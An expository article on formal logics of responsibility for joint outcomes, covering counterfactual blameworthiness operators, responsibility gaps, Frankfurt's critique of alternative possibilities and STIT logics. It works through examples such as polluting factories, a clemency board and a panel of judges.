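# Responsibility for Joint Outcomes and Collective Inaction: Formal Logics and the Philosophical Debate

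## What it means to be responsible for what several agents did

Moral philosophers, political theorists and logicians study responsibility for joint outcomes. They ask who, if anyone, deserves blame for an outcome that depends on the choices of several people, such as a committee's decision, a polluted river or a rescue that nobody attempted. It is obvious whom to blame when one person does one harmful thing, but it can be unclear when many people are involved. Suppose that herders share a pasture and each keeps adding animals until the grass runs out and they are all ruined. No single herder's animals were enough to ruin the pasture, and no single herder could have saved it by keeping a few at home. Grazing cattle is also not wrong in itself.

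The modern debate starts from what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson 1980) argues that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson thought that the usual solutions, which appeal to the hierarchy or to the collective, distort the notion of responsibility. He proposed to keep responsibility personal by examining what each official caused and whether the official acted willingly, and then testing the excuses officials offer on each count. In 2007 the philosopher Philip Pettit added a more radical worry, the problem of no hands, in which a group is responsible for an outcome although none of its members is. If such cases exist, people have a reason to arrange their affairs so that blame falls only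 on the group.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, found both conclusions premature. They complained that nobody had yet formally analysed how one person's conduct connects to an outcome many people produced, and they used game theory to do so. Logicians, many of them in computer science, have developed their own exact definitions, which do not agree.

### Which responsibility is in dispute

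Vincent (2011), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and traces several common disputes to confusion among them. The concept at issue here is backward-looking and concerns whether others may rightly hold a given agent to account for something that has happened.

That is different from having a duty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a speaker who says that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine means that the country ought to help. Groups can also have this forward-looking kind of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes it as concerned with who should remedy a harm and prevent the next one, so blame is not at issue.

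Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it. A young child can cause a fire without being responsible for it, and an adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch may have a complete excuse if they had no reason to expect it. Legal liability comes closer to responsibility, since the law of negligence also concerns harm that somebody could have prevented. But the law has purposes of its own, and Braham and van Hees note that it may be sensible to hold people liable for outcomes they did not author in order to give them an incentive.

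The remaining kind is moral responsibility for something that has already occurred. Braham and van Hees give three conditions for it: the agent's conduct came from an autonomous choice, the conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and the agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Most formal accounts assume autonomy and differ in how they define causation and the ability to do otherwise. Braham and van Hees also assume that all agents know which combinations of choices lead to which outcomes and are ignorant only of what the others will do.

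### A yellow light

A real accident supplies a small example. The uncle of the logician Pavel Naumov had recently bought his first car. As he approached a crossing the light turned yellow, and he braked. The lorry behind him was far too heavy to stop in time. It smashed into the car and broke his neck, though he recovered. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, put the situation in a table with two rows and two columns:

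| | Lorry driver brakes | Lorry driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncle brakes** | collision | collision |
| **Uncle continues** | no collision | no collision |

The uncle and the lorry driver are the *agents*, and each has two *actions*. An *action profile* consists of one action for each agent, so the table has four profiles, one in each cell. The table shows a *game form*, which consists of the agents, the actions available to them, and the outcome of each action profile. Game theorists usually add what each agent wants, which turns the game form into a game and lets them predict what the agents will do. Many definitions of responsibility don't need that information. A *group*, or coalition, is any set of agents.

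The table applies when each driver chooses without knowing the other's choice. If agents act in turn and can see earlier actions, a branching tree replaces it. Tables also grow fast. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, so Jiang and Naumov use logical formulas to describe their mechanisms when they study how hard the mechanisms are to check.

Omissions count as actions in a game form. "Continue" in the table is simply the omission of braking, and it has its own row like any other choice. Braham and van Hees treat "not shooting" in the same way, as any course of conduct that lacks a step shooting requires. This removes the puzzle of how an absence could cause anything, but it also counts too many omissions as causes. Suppose someone promises to water a neighbour's plant, fails to do it, and the plant dies. The Queen of England did not water the plant either, and if she had,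 it would have lived. Braham and van Hees, who take the example from the philosopher Helen Beebee, avoid counting the Queen's omission as a cause by leaving her out of the game. They acknowledge that whoever draws up the list of agents has already judged whose conduct is open to criticism, and they see no morally neutral way of doing it.

The same holds for the list of actions. Many people would blame the lorry driver for following too closely. The table can't represent that judgement because it begins when the light changes, and by then the driver can no longer keep a safe distance. If the table began a minute earlier, he would have a way to rule out the collision.

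### What a logic of responsibility adds

Ordinary propositional logic contains statements such as "the cars collide" and joins them with "not", "and" and "if". A logic of responsibility adds an operator, a symbol that takes an agent or a group together with a statement and forms a new statement: this agent, or this group, is responsible for this fact. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, write it B<sub>C</sub>φ and read it as "coalition C is blamable for φ". Whether the new statement is true depends on what actually took place, so they evaluate it at a *play*, meaning an action profile together with the outcome that followed. B<sub>C</sub>φ is true at a play on two conditions:

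- φ is true at that play;
- the members of C had some combination of actions such that φ is false in every play in which they carry it out, whatever the other agents do.

For a single agent this is *counterfactual responsibility*, which means that the outcome occurred and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In the yellow light example, φ is "the cars collide". The uncle is responsible in both cells of the top row, since driving on would have ruled out the collision. The lorry driver is responsible in neither, since nothing he could do in the table rules it out. In the bottom row there is no collision, so no one is responsible for one. The uncle counts as responsible even though he was trying to obey the law, because the operator identifies who had control over the outcome and leaves open whether that person did anything wrong.

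Naumov and Tao's example shows why the actual play matters. In July 2018 a four-year-old boy in California accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin, and the police arrested the girl's grandfather. In their model, the grandfather can hide the gun, in which case the girl lives, or leave it exposed, in which case she may live or die. If he leaves it exposed and she dies, he is blamable for her death because hiding the gun would have prevented it. If he leaves it exposed and she lives, he has acted in exactly the same way, but the operator does not apply because there was no death, so a different notion is needed for recklessness that does no harm.

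The second condition doesn't need to mention what the members of C actually did, because if they had carried out the preventing combination, φ would be false. It follows from the definition that nobody is blamable for something false, and that the empty group is never blamable, since it has no power to prevent anything. Any group that contains a blamable group is also blamable. The uncle and the lorry driver are therefore blamable as a pair for the collision, although the driver could have done nothing about it. This means that a group's being blamable is not, by itself, evidence that a particular member is blamable.

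Other logicians keep the operator and change the conditions. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023) uses one operator for counterfactual responsibility and another for seeing to it, roughly meaning that an agent's actual choice guaranteed an outcome that was not already inevitable. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) acknowledge in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that responsibility is a vague concept with many possible formal definitions.

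In all these versions responsibility is *binary*, meaning an agent either has it or lacks it. This follows from how such a logic interprets formulas. Shi identifies each formula with its truth set, the set of outcomes at which the formula is true. "The uncle is responsible for the collision" therefore stands for a set of outcomes, and a given outcome either belongs to that set or does not. Such a formula cannot express "one third responsible" or "more responsible than the driver". The advantage is that a verdict is a statement like any other, so one can negate it, combine it with others, or ask who is responsible for *it*.

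Those who want to measure degrees of responsibility do so by other means. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, assign a number to each agent's part in an outcome, and *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) adds a separate degree to a definition that its author calls binary. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) is a partial exception. It has four levels of praise and blame, but the level depends on which statements about the agent's obligations are true, and each statement is either true or false.

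### The possible answers

Another example from Jiang and Naumov leaves more room for disagreement. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition. The rules require each team to present a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour at the opening ceremony, and each of the three owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate. Ann appears in red, Bob in white and Charles in blue, and the judges disqualify the team.

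Perhaps all three dancers are responsible, since any of them might have thought to ask the others. Perhaps only Ann is, since no matching pair is possible without her. Each might be partly responsible, or the team might be responsible though no individual dancer is, or the outcome might be a muddle for which nobody is responsible. Philosophers and logicians have defended each of these types of answer for some joint outcome.

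Under the counterfactual operator, no dancer is individually responsible. Whatever Ann wears, both men may wear something else, and neither man can be sure of matching her. Ann and Bob are responsible as a pair, because they could both have worn red, which would have satisfied the rules whatever Charles did. The same is true of Ann and Charles. Bob and Charles are not responsible as a pair, because two men in red would not satisfy the rules if Ann wore white.

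The claim that each person is partly responsible is stronger than the claim that several people are responsible. Responsibility is *shared* if several agents each bear it, even if each bears all of it, and *divided* if each bears only a portion of a fixed total. Dividing responsibility requires numbers, which *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) derives from verdicts on groups by averaging how much an agent adds to the responsibility of the groups it might join. In the dancers example, averaging over every order in which the three could come together gives Ann two thirds of the responsibility and each man one sixth.

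The answer "only the group" is easy to reach in logic. Suppose that each action profile leads to exactly one outcome, and that at least one profile would have avoided the harm. Then all the agents together could have chosen that profile, so the group of everyone is responsible. The members need not share a purpose or even know of one another. Philosophers generally require more of a responsible group, and they dispute whether a group can form intentions or be at fault in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948 on the ground that only individuals bear moral responsibility. David Cooper replied twenty years later that people do blame clubs and nations, and that such blame implies nothing about particular members, because a club can outlive its members. Philosophers also dispute whether a group's blame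 passes down to the people in it. Someone who accepts both the operator's result for the individual dancers and Lewis's view of groups has to conclude that nobody is responsible for the disqualification.

Logicians use the term *responsibility gap*, or responsibility void, for an outcome for which no individual agent is responsible. On the counterfactual definition, the dancers' disqualification is a responsibility gap even though two pairs of dancers are responsible for it. The term therefore covers cases where only a group is responsible as well as cases where nobody is.

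*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) distinguishes its own use of "responsibility gap" from a second one, which refers to harm done by something that lacks moral agency, such as a small child, an animal or, in many discussions, an AI system. When an ordinary car works as its makers specified, people hold the driver responsible for what it does, but an autonomous system may have no human operator to hold responsible, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes. Jiang and Naumov think the phrase has essentially the same meaning in both literatures. The causes differ, though, and so would the remedies. A rule that made owners responsible for their machines could close the second kind of gap, but not the one in the case of Ann, Bob and Charles, who are competent adults. Their gap comes entirely from how control over the outcome was divided among them.

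## Two factories that poison a river

The verdict on the three dancers depended on how the competition's rules divided control among them. An example about pollution shows how much a verdict can change when only the quantities do. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, described two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. He asked which company is the cause if the lethal dose is 120 kg, 80 kg or 50 kg. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, turned this into a question about responsibility. In their version 15 kg is always enough to kill the fish, and the factories' stocks vary. Factory A and factory B decide simultaneously whether to dump everything they have or keep it. (Some verdicts change if one factory goes first and the other sees what it did.)

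The table shows which factories are individually responsible whenever the fish die.

| Stocks of A and B | The fish die if | Both dump | Only A dumps | Only B dumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg and 10 kg | A dumps | A | A | fish live |
| 10 kg and 10 kg | both dump | A and B | fish live | fish live |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | either dumps | nobody | nobody | nobody |

If A has 20 kg of waste and B has 10 kg, only A can save the fish. It can do so by keeping its waste, because B's 10 kg is harmless on its own. If each has 10 kg, either factory can save the fish alone, so both are responsible if the fish die. Logicians call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and Jiang and Naumov count it as a defect, since each factory may pollute and then blame the other. If each has 20 kg, neither factory can save the fish, because the other may dump its waste. All three profiles in which the fish die then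 belong to the responsibility gap.

As in the yellow-light example, an agent is counterfactually responsible if the harm occurred and one of the agent's actions would have prevented it whatever the others did. If *a* stands for "A dumps" and *b* for "B dumps", then with 20 kg each the fish die when *a* ∨ *b* ("*a* or *b*") is true. A is therefore responsible only if ∃*a* ∀*b* ¬(*a* ∨ *b*), which means that A has a choice that keeps the fish alive whatever B does. A has no such choice, because the fish die if B dumps even when A keeps its waste, so A is not responsible. With 20 kg for A and 10 kg for B, the fish die only when *a* is true, so A could prevent their death by keeping its waste and is responsible if they die.

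Who is responsible also depends on how one describes the harm. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three lakes and three factories, where each factory must dump into one of the two lakes it borders, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish there. Suppose two factories dump into the lake they share. Each could have guaranteed that the fish there would survive by using its other lake, so each is responsible for the deaths in that lake. But no factory could have guaranteed that the fish would survive in all three lakes, so nobody is responsible if the harm is "fish die somewhere". Mohsen and Naumov choose this wider description because they don't want to credit a factory with preventing harm when it only moves the danger to another lake.

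### Whatever the others do, or given what they did

The hardest verdict in the table to accept concerns a lone polluter with 20 kg. Suppose A dumps its waste and B keeps its own. A's waste alone killed the fish, and they would have lived if A had kept it. A still escapes responsibility, because B *might* have dumped.

Under a looser test, A is responsible if it could have prevented the deaths given what B actually did. A could have, so its dumping is a *but-for cause*: but for the dumping, the fish would have lived. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar define a form of responsibility along these lines, called causal backward responsibility, and prove that it matches but-for causation under their translation of causal models into games. An agent who could have prevented an outcome whatever the others did could also have prevented it given what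 they did, so anyone responsible under the strict test is also responsible under the looser one. The converse is false. In the river example, the lone polluter when each factory has 20 kg is responsible under the looser test but not the strict one, and this is the only case where the two tests differ. If both factories dump 20 kg, neither is responsible under the looser test either, because each factory's waste would have killed the fish without the other's.

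Baier and colleagues use the game of matching pennies to show what the looser test leaves out. Two players independently choose heads or tails, and the unwanted event is a mismatch. If one picks heads and the other tails, either could have prevented the mismatch by switching. But neither knew what the other would pick, so it seems wrong to say that either had the power to prevent it in any useful sense.

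This excuse is much weaker for factory A. A player who switches to tails may cause the mismatch they want to avoid, but A can't endanger the fish by keeping its waste, and may save them. A could therefore tell which option was safer without guessing B's choice. The strict definition treats the two cases alike because it counts only actions that guarantee the outcome won't occur, and neither switching to tails nor keeping the waste guarantees that.

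Ordinary talk about ability doesn't settle which test to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reports no consensus on which facts to hold fixed when judging what someone could have done. In its example, Keyne hands his wallet to a mugger who is threatening to kill him. He could have refused in the sense that he controlled his arm. But if we hold fixed his wish to stay alive, he had no other option. For the factories, the dispute is over whether to hold fixed what B did.

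### The logic of blame for groups

With 20 and 20 kg, the two factories together could have saved the fish by both keeping their waste. Naumov and Tao's operator B<sub>C</sub>φ, "coalition C is blamable for φ", covers this case. In symbols, its truth condition is:

(δ, ω) ⊩ B<sub>C</sub>φ if and only if (δ, ω) ⊩ φ and there is an *s* ∈ Δ<sup>C</sup> such that, for every play (δ′, ω′), if *s* =<sub>C</sub> δ′ then (δ′, ω′) ⊮ φ.

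Here δ is an action profile, ω is the outcome that followed, and ⊩ means "makes true". Δ<sup>C</sup> contains every combination of actions open to the members of C, and *s* =<sub>C</sub> δ′ means that the members of C act in δ′ as they do in *s*. For the pair of factories, *s* is the combination in which both keep their waste. The pair is therefore blamable in all three profiles that kill the fish.

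The logic has a second operator, N, where Nφ means that φ is true in every play. ¬N¬φ then means that φ is true in at least one play. Besides the laws of propositional logic, Naumov and Tao use eight axioms, and three of them matter most for the river:

- Monotonicity: B<sub>C</sub>φ → B<sub>D</sub>φ, where C ⊆ D. If a group is blamable, so is every larger group that contains it.
- Fairness: B<sub>C</sub>φ → N(φ → B<sub>C</sub>φ). If a group is blamable for φ in one play, it is blamable for φ in every play where φ is true.
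- Joint Responsibility: (¬N¬B<sub>C</sub>φ ∧ ¬N¬B<sub>D</sub>ψ) → ((φ ∨ ψ) → B<sub>C∪D</sub>(φ ∨ ψ)), where C and D have no member in common. If C is blamable for φ in some play and D is blamable for ψ in some play, then C and D together are blamable for "φ or ψ" whenever it is true.

Let φ be "A dumps" and ψ be "B dumps". Since each factory controls its own waste, there is a play in which A is blamable for φ and a play in which B is blamable for ψ. With 20 kg each, the fish die exactly when "φ or ψ" is true, so the Joint Responsibility axiom implies that A and B are blamable together whenever the fish die. The axiom holds because the groups do not overlap, so each can carry out its own preventing actions without interfering with the other.

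Fairness makes it hard to revise the operator so that it blames a lone polluter. If the revised operator made A blamable when only A dumps 20 kg and still obeyed Fairness, A would also be blamable when only B dumps. A revision that blames only the actual polluter must therefore abandon Fairness, and with it the idea that blame depends only on what agents were able to do and whether the harm occurred.

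Naumov and Tao prove that their system is sound and complete. Soundness means that everything derivable from the axioms is true in every play of every game. The principle that if a pair is blamable, at least one of its members is therefore cannot be derived, since the river with 20 and 20 kg is a counterexample. Completeness means that if φ cannot be derived from a set of assumptions X, some game has a play in which everything in X is true and φ is false. Naumov and Tao construct such a game, in which each agent acts by vetoing a formula. Whenever a group could be blamable for a formula and all its members veto it, the formula is false. The axioms thus yield every general law about this operator that the language can express, but completeness does not establish that the operator correctly represents blame.

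### Keeping idle members out

Monotonicity made the uncle and the lorry driver blamable as a pair. With 20 and 10 kg, it likewise extends blame from factory A alone to A and B as a pair. If the agents also included an upstream bakery with no waste, A and the bakery would be blamable as a pair too.

The usual remedy is to blame only a *minimal coalition*, a group that could have prevented the outcome although none of its smaller subgroups could have. In Naumov and Tao's notation, C must satisfy B<sub>C</sub>φ while B<sub>D</sub>φ is false for every D strictly inside C. It is enough to remove one member at a time, since by Monotonicity any smaller blamable group would make one of these reduced groups blamable as well. For the river, the minimal coalitions are:

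- A alone, with 20 and 10 kg;
- A alone and also B alone, with 10 and 10 kg;
- A and B together, with 20 and 20 kg.

This separates two situations that the unrestricted operator only partly distinguishes. The pair is blamable whether each factory dumped 10 kg or 20 kg, but saving the fish required both of them only when each dumped 20 kg.

Baier and colleagues build minimality into all their definitions. Naumov and Tao (2018) deliberately leave it out of the definition in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, which also requires a group to have known its preventing strategy. They appeal to ordinary English, citing a headline about millennials being blamed for the decline of American cheese, which doesn't imply that no millennial likes the cheese. The headline does show that people blame groups without meaning every member, but it doesn't support adding outsiders to the group. Monotonicity allows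 that too, so if millennials are blamable, millennials together with their grandparents are as well.

Minimality removes only members whose cooperation was unnecessary. When A alone dumps 20 kg, the minimal coalition still contains B, because the fish were safe only if B also held back. Anyone who blames each member for what the pair is responsible for will therefore blame B, which kept its waste and did nothing wrong.

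### The principle that Frankfurt rejected

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected as false the idea behind counterfactual responsibility, although logicians usually trace the concept to him, and Jiang and Naumov describe it as a definition he suggested. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) called this idea the principle of alternate possibilities. Most people now call it the *principle of alternative possibilities*. It holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done "only if" they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt observed that practically nobody questioned it.

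The principle owes much of its appeal to cases such as one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People blame Kurt for stealing John's lunch, but stop if they learn that a bully forced him to do it. Frankfurt argued that coercion both makes the person act and removes the alternatives. To find out which of these excuses the person, we need a case where the alternatives are gone but their absence plays no part in what the person does.

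Frankfurt began with an example in which Jones decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, the threat excuses him. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thought he was fully responsible, even though the threat would have made him do the same thing anyway. One objection is that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example.

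In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal himself. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him do it by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Frankfurt lets readers pick whatever means they think would truly remove the alternative. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does not intervene. Jones couldn't have avoided the action, but Frankfurt held that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because everything happened as if Black had not been there.

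The example can be written as a game form in which Jones either acts or holds back, and Black either forces him or stays out. The deed happens unless Jones holds back and Black stays out. This has the same structure as the river with 20 and 20 kg, with Jones as the factory that dumped and Black as the one that didn't. Neither of Jones's options guarantees that the deed won't happen, so he is not responsible for it on the counterfactual definition. Black isn't responsible either, since staying out would not stop Jones from acting. Only the two together are responsible. This is still true if Black waits to see what Jones does, because once Jones has acted, Black can no longer prevent the deed.

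Frankfurt's attack therefore applies to only one half of the logicians' definition. The principle he denied states a necessary condition for responsibility, and the definition treats that condition as sufficient too. The sufficiency half has its own problems. Kurt might have taken John's lunch by an innocent mistake, and then he doesn't deserve blame even though he could have left it alone. But responsibility gaps come from the necessity half. To report a gap, a logician has to infer that nobody is responsible from the fact that nobody could have prevented the outcome, and that inference is invalid if Frankfurt is right.

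### What a logician can reply

One reply is that Black has left Jones an alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out this "flicker of freedom" response, in which Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different one. Frankfurt himself conceded that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black makes him.

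In the logic, this changes the description of the outcome, as with the lakes. Jones can rule out "Jones does the deed of his own accord" by holding back, so he is counterfactually responsible for that outcome. Similarly, the lone polluter is responsible for "A's waste enters the river". But this doesn't make Jones responsible for the deed, or A for the dead fish. Another of Naumov and Tao's axioms, Blame for Cause, allows an inference from a broad description to a narrower one that is also true, but no axiom allows the reverse, and the lakes example shows why none could. It is also odd to base blame for a serious wrong on the ability to give a different sign, especially an involuntary twitch.

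Under the looser but-for test, Jones is responsible for the deed only if we ignore Black's plan to step in. Black actually did nothing, and if we hold that fixed, there would have been no deed had Jones held back. Baier and colleagues instead hold whole strategies fixed, including conditional ones like Black's. They illustrate the difference with a bodyguard who puts an antidote into someone's coffee. An assassin who wants to make the bodyguard, an old friend, look important poisons the coffee only because he has seen the antidote go in. The drinker survives, but would also have survived without the antidote, so the bodyguard is not responsible for the survival. By the same reasoning, Jones is not responsible for the deed, because Black would have stepped in if Jones had held back. The lone polluter can still be responsible under the but-for test, as long as B has no plan to dump if A refrains.

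A logician might instead defend the principle and accept that Jones is not responsible for the deed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents several arguments for the principle. One is that we tend not to blame people who act under compulsion, such as kleptomaniacs. Opponents answer that these people may lack other capacities that responsibility requires, so the missing alternatives may not be what excuses them. Another argument is that it is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't avoid, but anyone persuaded by Frankfurt's example will doubt that too.

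The alternative is to claim less for the operator. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge in a footnote that Frankfurt constructed examples in which the definition misses the intuitive notion of moral responsibility, but they still use it. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, accepts that Frankfurt's examples separate responsibility from control, although he denies that they show responsibility to be compatible with determinism. If Fischer is right about the separation, the operator tracks only control. It can still help someone design a decision procedure in which at least one person is able to stop a disaster, but it doesn't tell the designer whom to blame afterwards. The definition ignores whether an action was enough by itself to bring about the outcome, which may matter more for blame. Jones's choice was enough to bring about the deed, and A's 20 kg was enough to kill the fish.

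## A clemency board and a governor who both refuse

In many American states, a prisoner on death row can escape execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support the petition. Jiang and Naumov suppose that the two decide at the same moment and both refuse. After the execution, DNA evidence proves the prisoner innocent.

| | Governor agrees | Governor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Board agrees** | prisoner lives | prisoner dies |
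| **Board refuses** | prisoner dies | prisoner dies |

The table has the same structure as the river example in which each factory has 20 kg of waste, so neither party is counterfactually responsible for the death. But each refusal guaranteed the prisoner's death whatever the other party did, so many people would hold both responsible.

STIT, short for "seeing to it that", is a family of logics built on this idea of an action that guarantees its result. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, trace it to Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff, who held that any sentence about an agent doing something can be rephrased as "the agent sees to it that φ". The rephrased sentence states the result but not how the agent brought it about, so a governor who signs a refusal and one who lets the deadline pass both see to it that the petition fails.

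### Moments, histories and choices

STIT represents time as a tree. In *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) build the models from four components.

A *moment* is a point in the tree, with a single past behind it and possibly many futures ahead. A *history* is a complete path through the tree, or one full course of events. Many histories can pass through the same moment, so a statement about what will happen is true or false only relative to a moment and a history together. Let *m* be the moment at which the board and the governor decide. Four histories pass through it:

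- *h*₁: both refuse, and the prisoner dies;
- *h*₂: the board refuses, the governor agrees, and the prisoner dies;
- *h*₃: the board agrees, the governor refuses, and the prisoner dies;
- *h*₄: both agree, and the prisoner lives.

Each agent's options at a moment divide the histories through that moment into non-overlapping sets, called *choice cells*. An agent's choice confines the future to one cell but does not settle which history in that cell comes about. The board's cells are the rows of the table, {*h*₁, *h*₂} for refusing and {*h*₃, *h*₄} for agreeing. The governor's cells are the columns, {*h*₁, *h*₃} for refusing and {*h*₂, *h*₄} for agreeing.

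The last condition is *independence of agents*, which requires that any combination of cells, one for each agent, share at least one history. The board's refusal and the governor's agreement, for instance, share *h*₂. No agent can therefore block another's option by choosing at the same moment. Herzig and colleagues doubt that this is true of actions in general. Two people may each be able to walk through a narrow door if the other waits, but they can't both walk through at once. They can both *decide* to, however, and since the board and the governor are only deciding, independence is a fair assumption here.

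### What it takes to see to something

The simplest STIT operator bears the name of the logician Brian Chellas. Write Cstit<sub>i</sub>φ for "agent *i* sees to it that φ" in his sense. Its truth condition is:

Cstit<sub>i</sub>φ is true at *m* and *h* if and only if φ is true at *m* and *h*′ for every history *h*′ in the same choice cell of *i* as *h*.

By this test an agent sees to everything inevitable. Whatever the board does, 2 + 2 = 4 is true throughout its cell, so the board sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. That is harmless in a logic of action, but nobody should be responsible for arithmetic. In *The deliberative stit*, published in 1995, John Horty and Nuel Belnap studied an operator that excludes such cases by adding a *negative condition*:

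Dstit<sub>i</sub>φ is true at *m* and *h* if and only if Cstit<sub>i</sub>φ is true there and φ is false on at least one history through *m*.

We can define each operator in terms of the other using □φ, which means that φ is true on every history through the moment. In *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) state that Dstit<sub>i</sub>φ is equivalent to Cstit<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ ¬□φ, and Cstit<sub>i</sub>φ to Dstit<sub>i</sub>φ ∨ □φ. The deliberative operator is the one that matters for responsibility, so "sees to it" has that sense from here on.

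Suppose that both refuse, so the actual history is *h*₁. The board's cell is {*h*₁, *h*₂}, and the prisoner dies on both histories. The prisoner lives on *h*₄, which satisfies the negative condition. The board therefore sees to the death. The governor's cell is {*h*₁, *h*₃}, and the same reasoning applies. The verdicts for all three ways in which the prisoner can die are:

| Who refused | Who sees to the death | Who is counterfactually responsible |
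|---|---|---|
| both | the board, and also the governor | nobody |
| only the board | the board | nobody |
| only the governor | the governor | nobody |

STIT thus attributes the outcome to whoever refused and not to whoever agreed. It also gives the intuitive result that the lone polluter with 20 kg sees to the death of the fish, while the factory that kept its waste does not. Its result for Jones matches Frankfurt's view, since Jones sees to the deed by choosing it, even though Black would have forced him had he not chosen it.

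The negative condition is much weaker than a requirement that the agent be able to prevent the outcome. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, give the example of an athlete who decides not to compete in the Olympics. She sees to it that she wins no gold medal, because she might have won one had she competed, even though she could not have guaranteed it. Likewise, the governor could not have brought about *h*₄ alone, but the condition is met because *h*₄ was possible.

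Independence explains why the last two columns of the table differ so sharply. Suppose the board sees to the death, and the governor had some choice that kept the prisoner alive whatever the board did. Independence requires these two choices to share a history, in which the prisoner would both die and live. So if one agent sees to an outcome, no other agent choosing at that moment can be counterfactually responsible for it, and if two agents each see to it, neither can be.

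Whether the governor or the board sees to the death depends only on that agent's own cell, so neither can be excused by the other's refusal. This will appeal to anyone who thinks two wrongdoers should not be able to clear each other. A defender of the governor will reply that the governor's refusal makes no difference if the board's refusal also guarantees the death.

### Three judges

STIT also has operators for groups. A group's choice cell is the intersection of its members' cells, which contains the histories that their choices together leave open. Replacing the single agent with a group *J* in the two truth conditions gives Cstit<sub>J</sub>φ and Dstit<sub>J</sub>φ. When the board and the governor both refuse, the pair's cell is {*h*₁}, so the pair sees to the death, and so does each of them alone. When both agree, the pair's cell is {*h*₄}, and the pair sees to the prisoner's survival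 although neither does so alone.

Suppose a panel of three judges decides by majority vote whether to confirm a death sentence, and all three vote to confirm. Eight histories pass through the moment of voting, one for each combination of votes. The first judge's vote leaves four of them open, including one on which the other two vote against and the sentence fails. So the first judge does not see to the sentence, and neither does the second or the third. Any two of them do, because once two judges have voted to confirm, the sentence stands whatever the third does, and it would have failed if all three had voted against. No judge is counterfactually responsible either, since the other two could outvote a lone dissenter. The sentence is therefore a responsibility gap on both definitions, even though every pair of judges is responsible on both.

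The panel as a whole also sees to the sentence, because Monotonicity holds for seeing to it as it does for blame. If a group *J* sees to φ and *K* contains *J*, then *K* sees to φ:

1. The cell of *K* is the cell of *J* intersected with the cells of any further members, so it lies inside the cell of *J*, and φ is true throughout it.
2. φ is false on some history through the moment, which is a fact that does not depend on the group.

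The law causes trouble when the vote is split. Suppose the third judge votes against the sentence. The first two see to the sentence, so by the law all three do, and the dissenter belongs to a group responsible for what the dissenter opposed. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, objects that nearly all STIT logics have this feature and that the existing alternative errs in the opposite direction. Logics of *strict joint agency* apply much the same remedy as minimal coalitions, so no group brings about a result that a smaller group within it brings about. This excludes the dissenter, but it also means a unanimous panel does not bring about its own sentence, because each pair of judges already does.

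Troquard looks at how the members of a group help one another. Agent a successfully assists agent b to achieve φ if b tries to achieve φ and a brings it about that φ comes true if b tries. A group brings about φ if a network of such assistance links all its members. A judge who votes against the sentence neither tries to pass it nor helps anyone else to do so, and so is not among those who bring it about. Troquard builds this on the logic of "bringing it about", a rival to STIT that does not assume independence. The drawback is that whoever applies the logic must specify which networks count.

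### What is hard to compute

Ming Xu gave a complete set of axioms for the Chellas operator for individual agents. They consist of the standard laws for "true throughout the cell" and "true on every history", plus the principles that every agent sees to whatever is inevitable and that agents choose independently. Balbiani and colleagues simplified the system by showing that the symbol □ is unnecessary with two or more agents, because "φ is inevitable" is equivalent to "one agent sees to it that another sees to it that φ", both in the Chellas sense. In the clemency case, for example, the board's cell at *h*₁ contains *h*₁ and *h*₂. If the board sees to it there that the governor sees to it that φ, then φ is true throughout the governor's cells around those two histories, {*h*₁, *h*₃} and {*h*₂, *h*₄}. These cells cover all four histories, so φ is inevitable.

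An awkward consequence of this, as Herzig and colleagues point out, is that no agent can make another bring about anything that wasn't already inevitable. A model in which the governor and the board choose simultaneously therefore could not represent the governor bullying the board into refusing.

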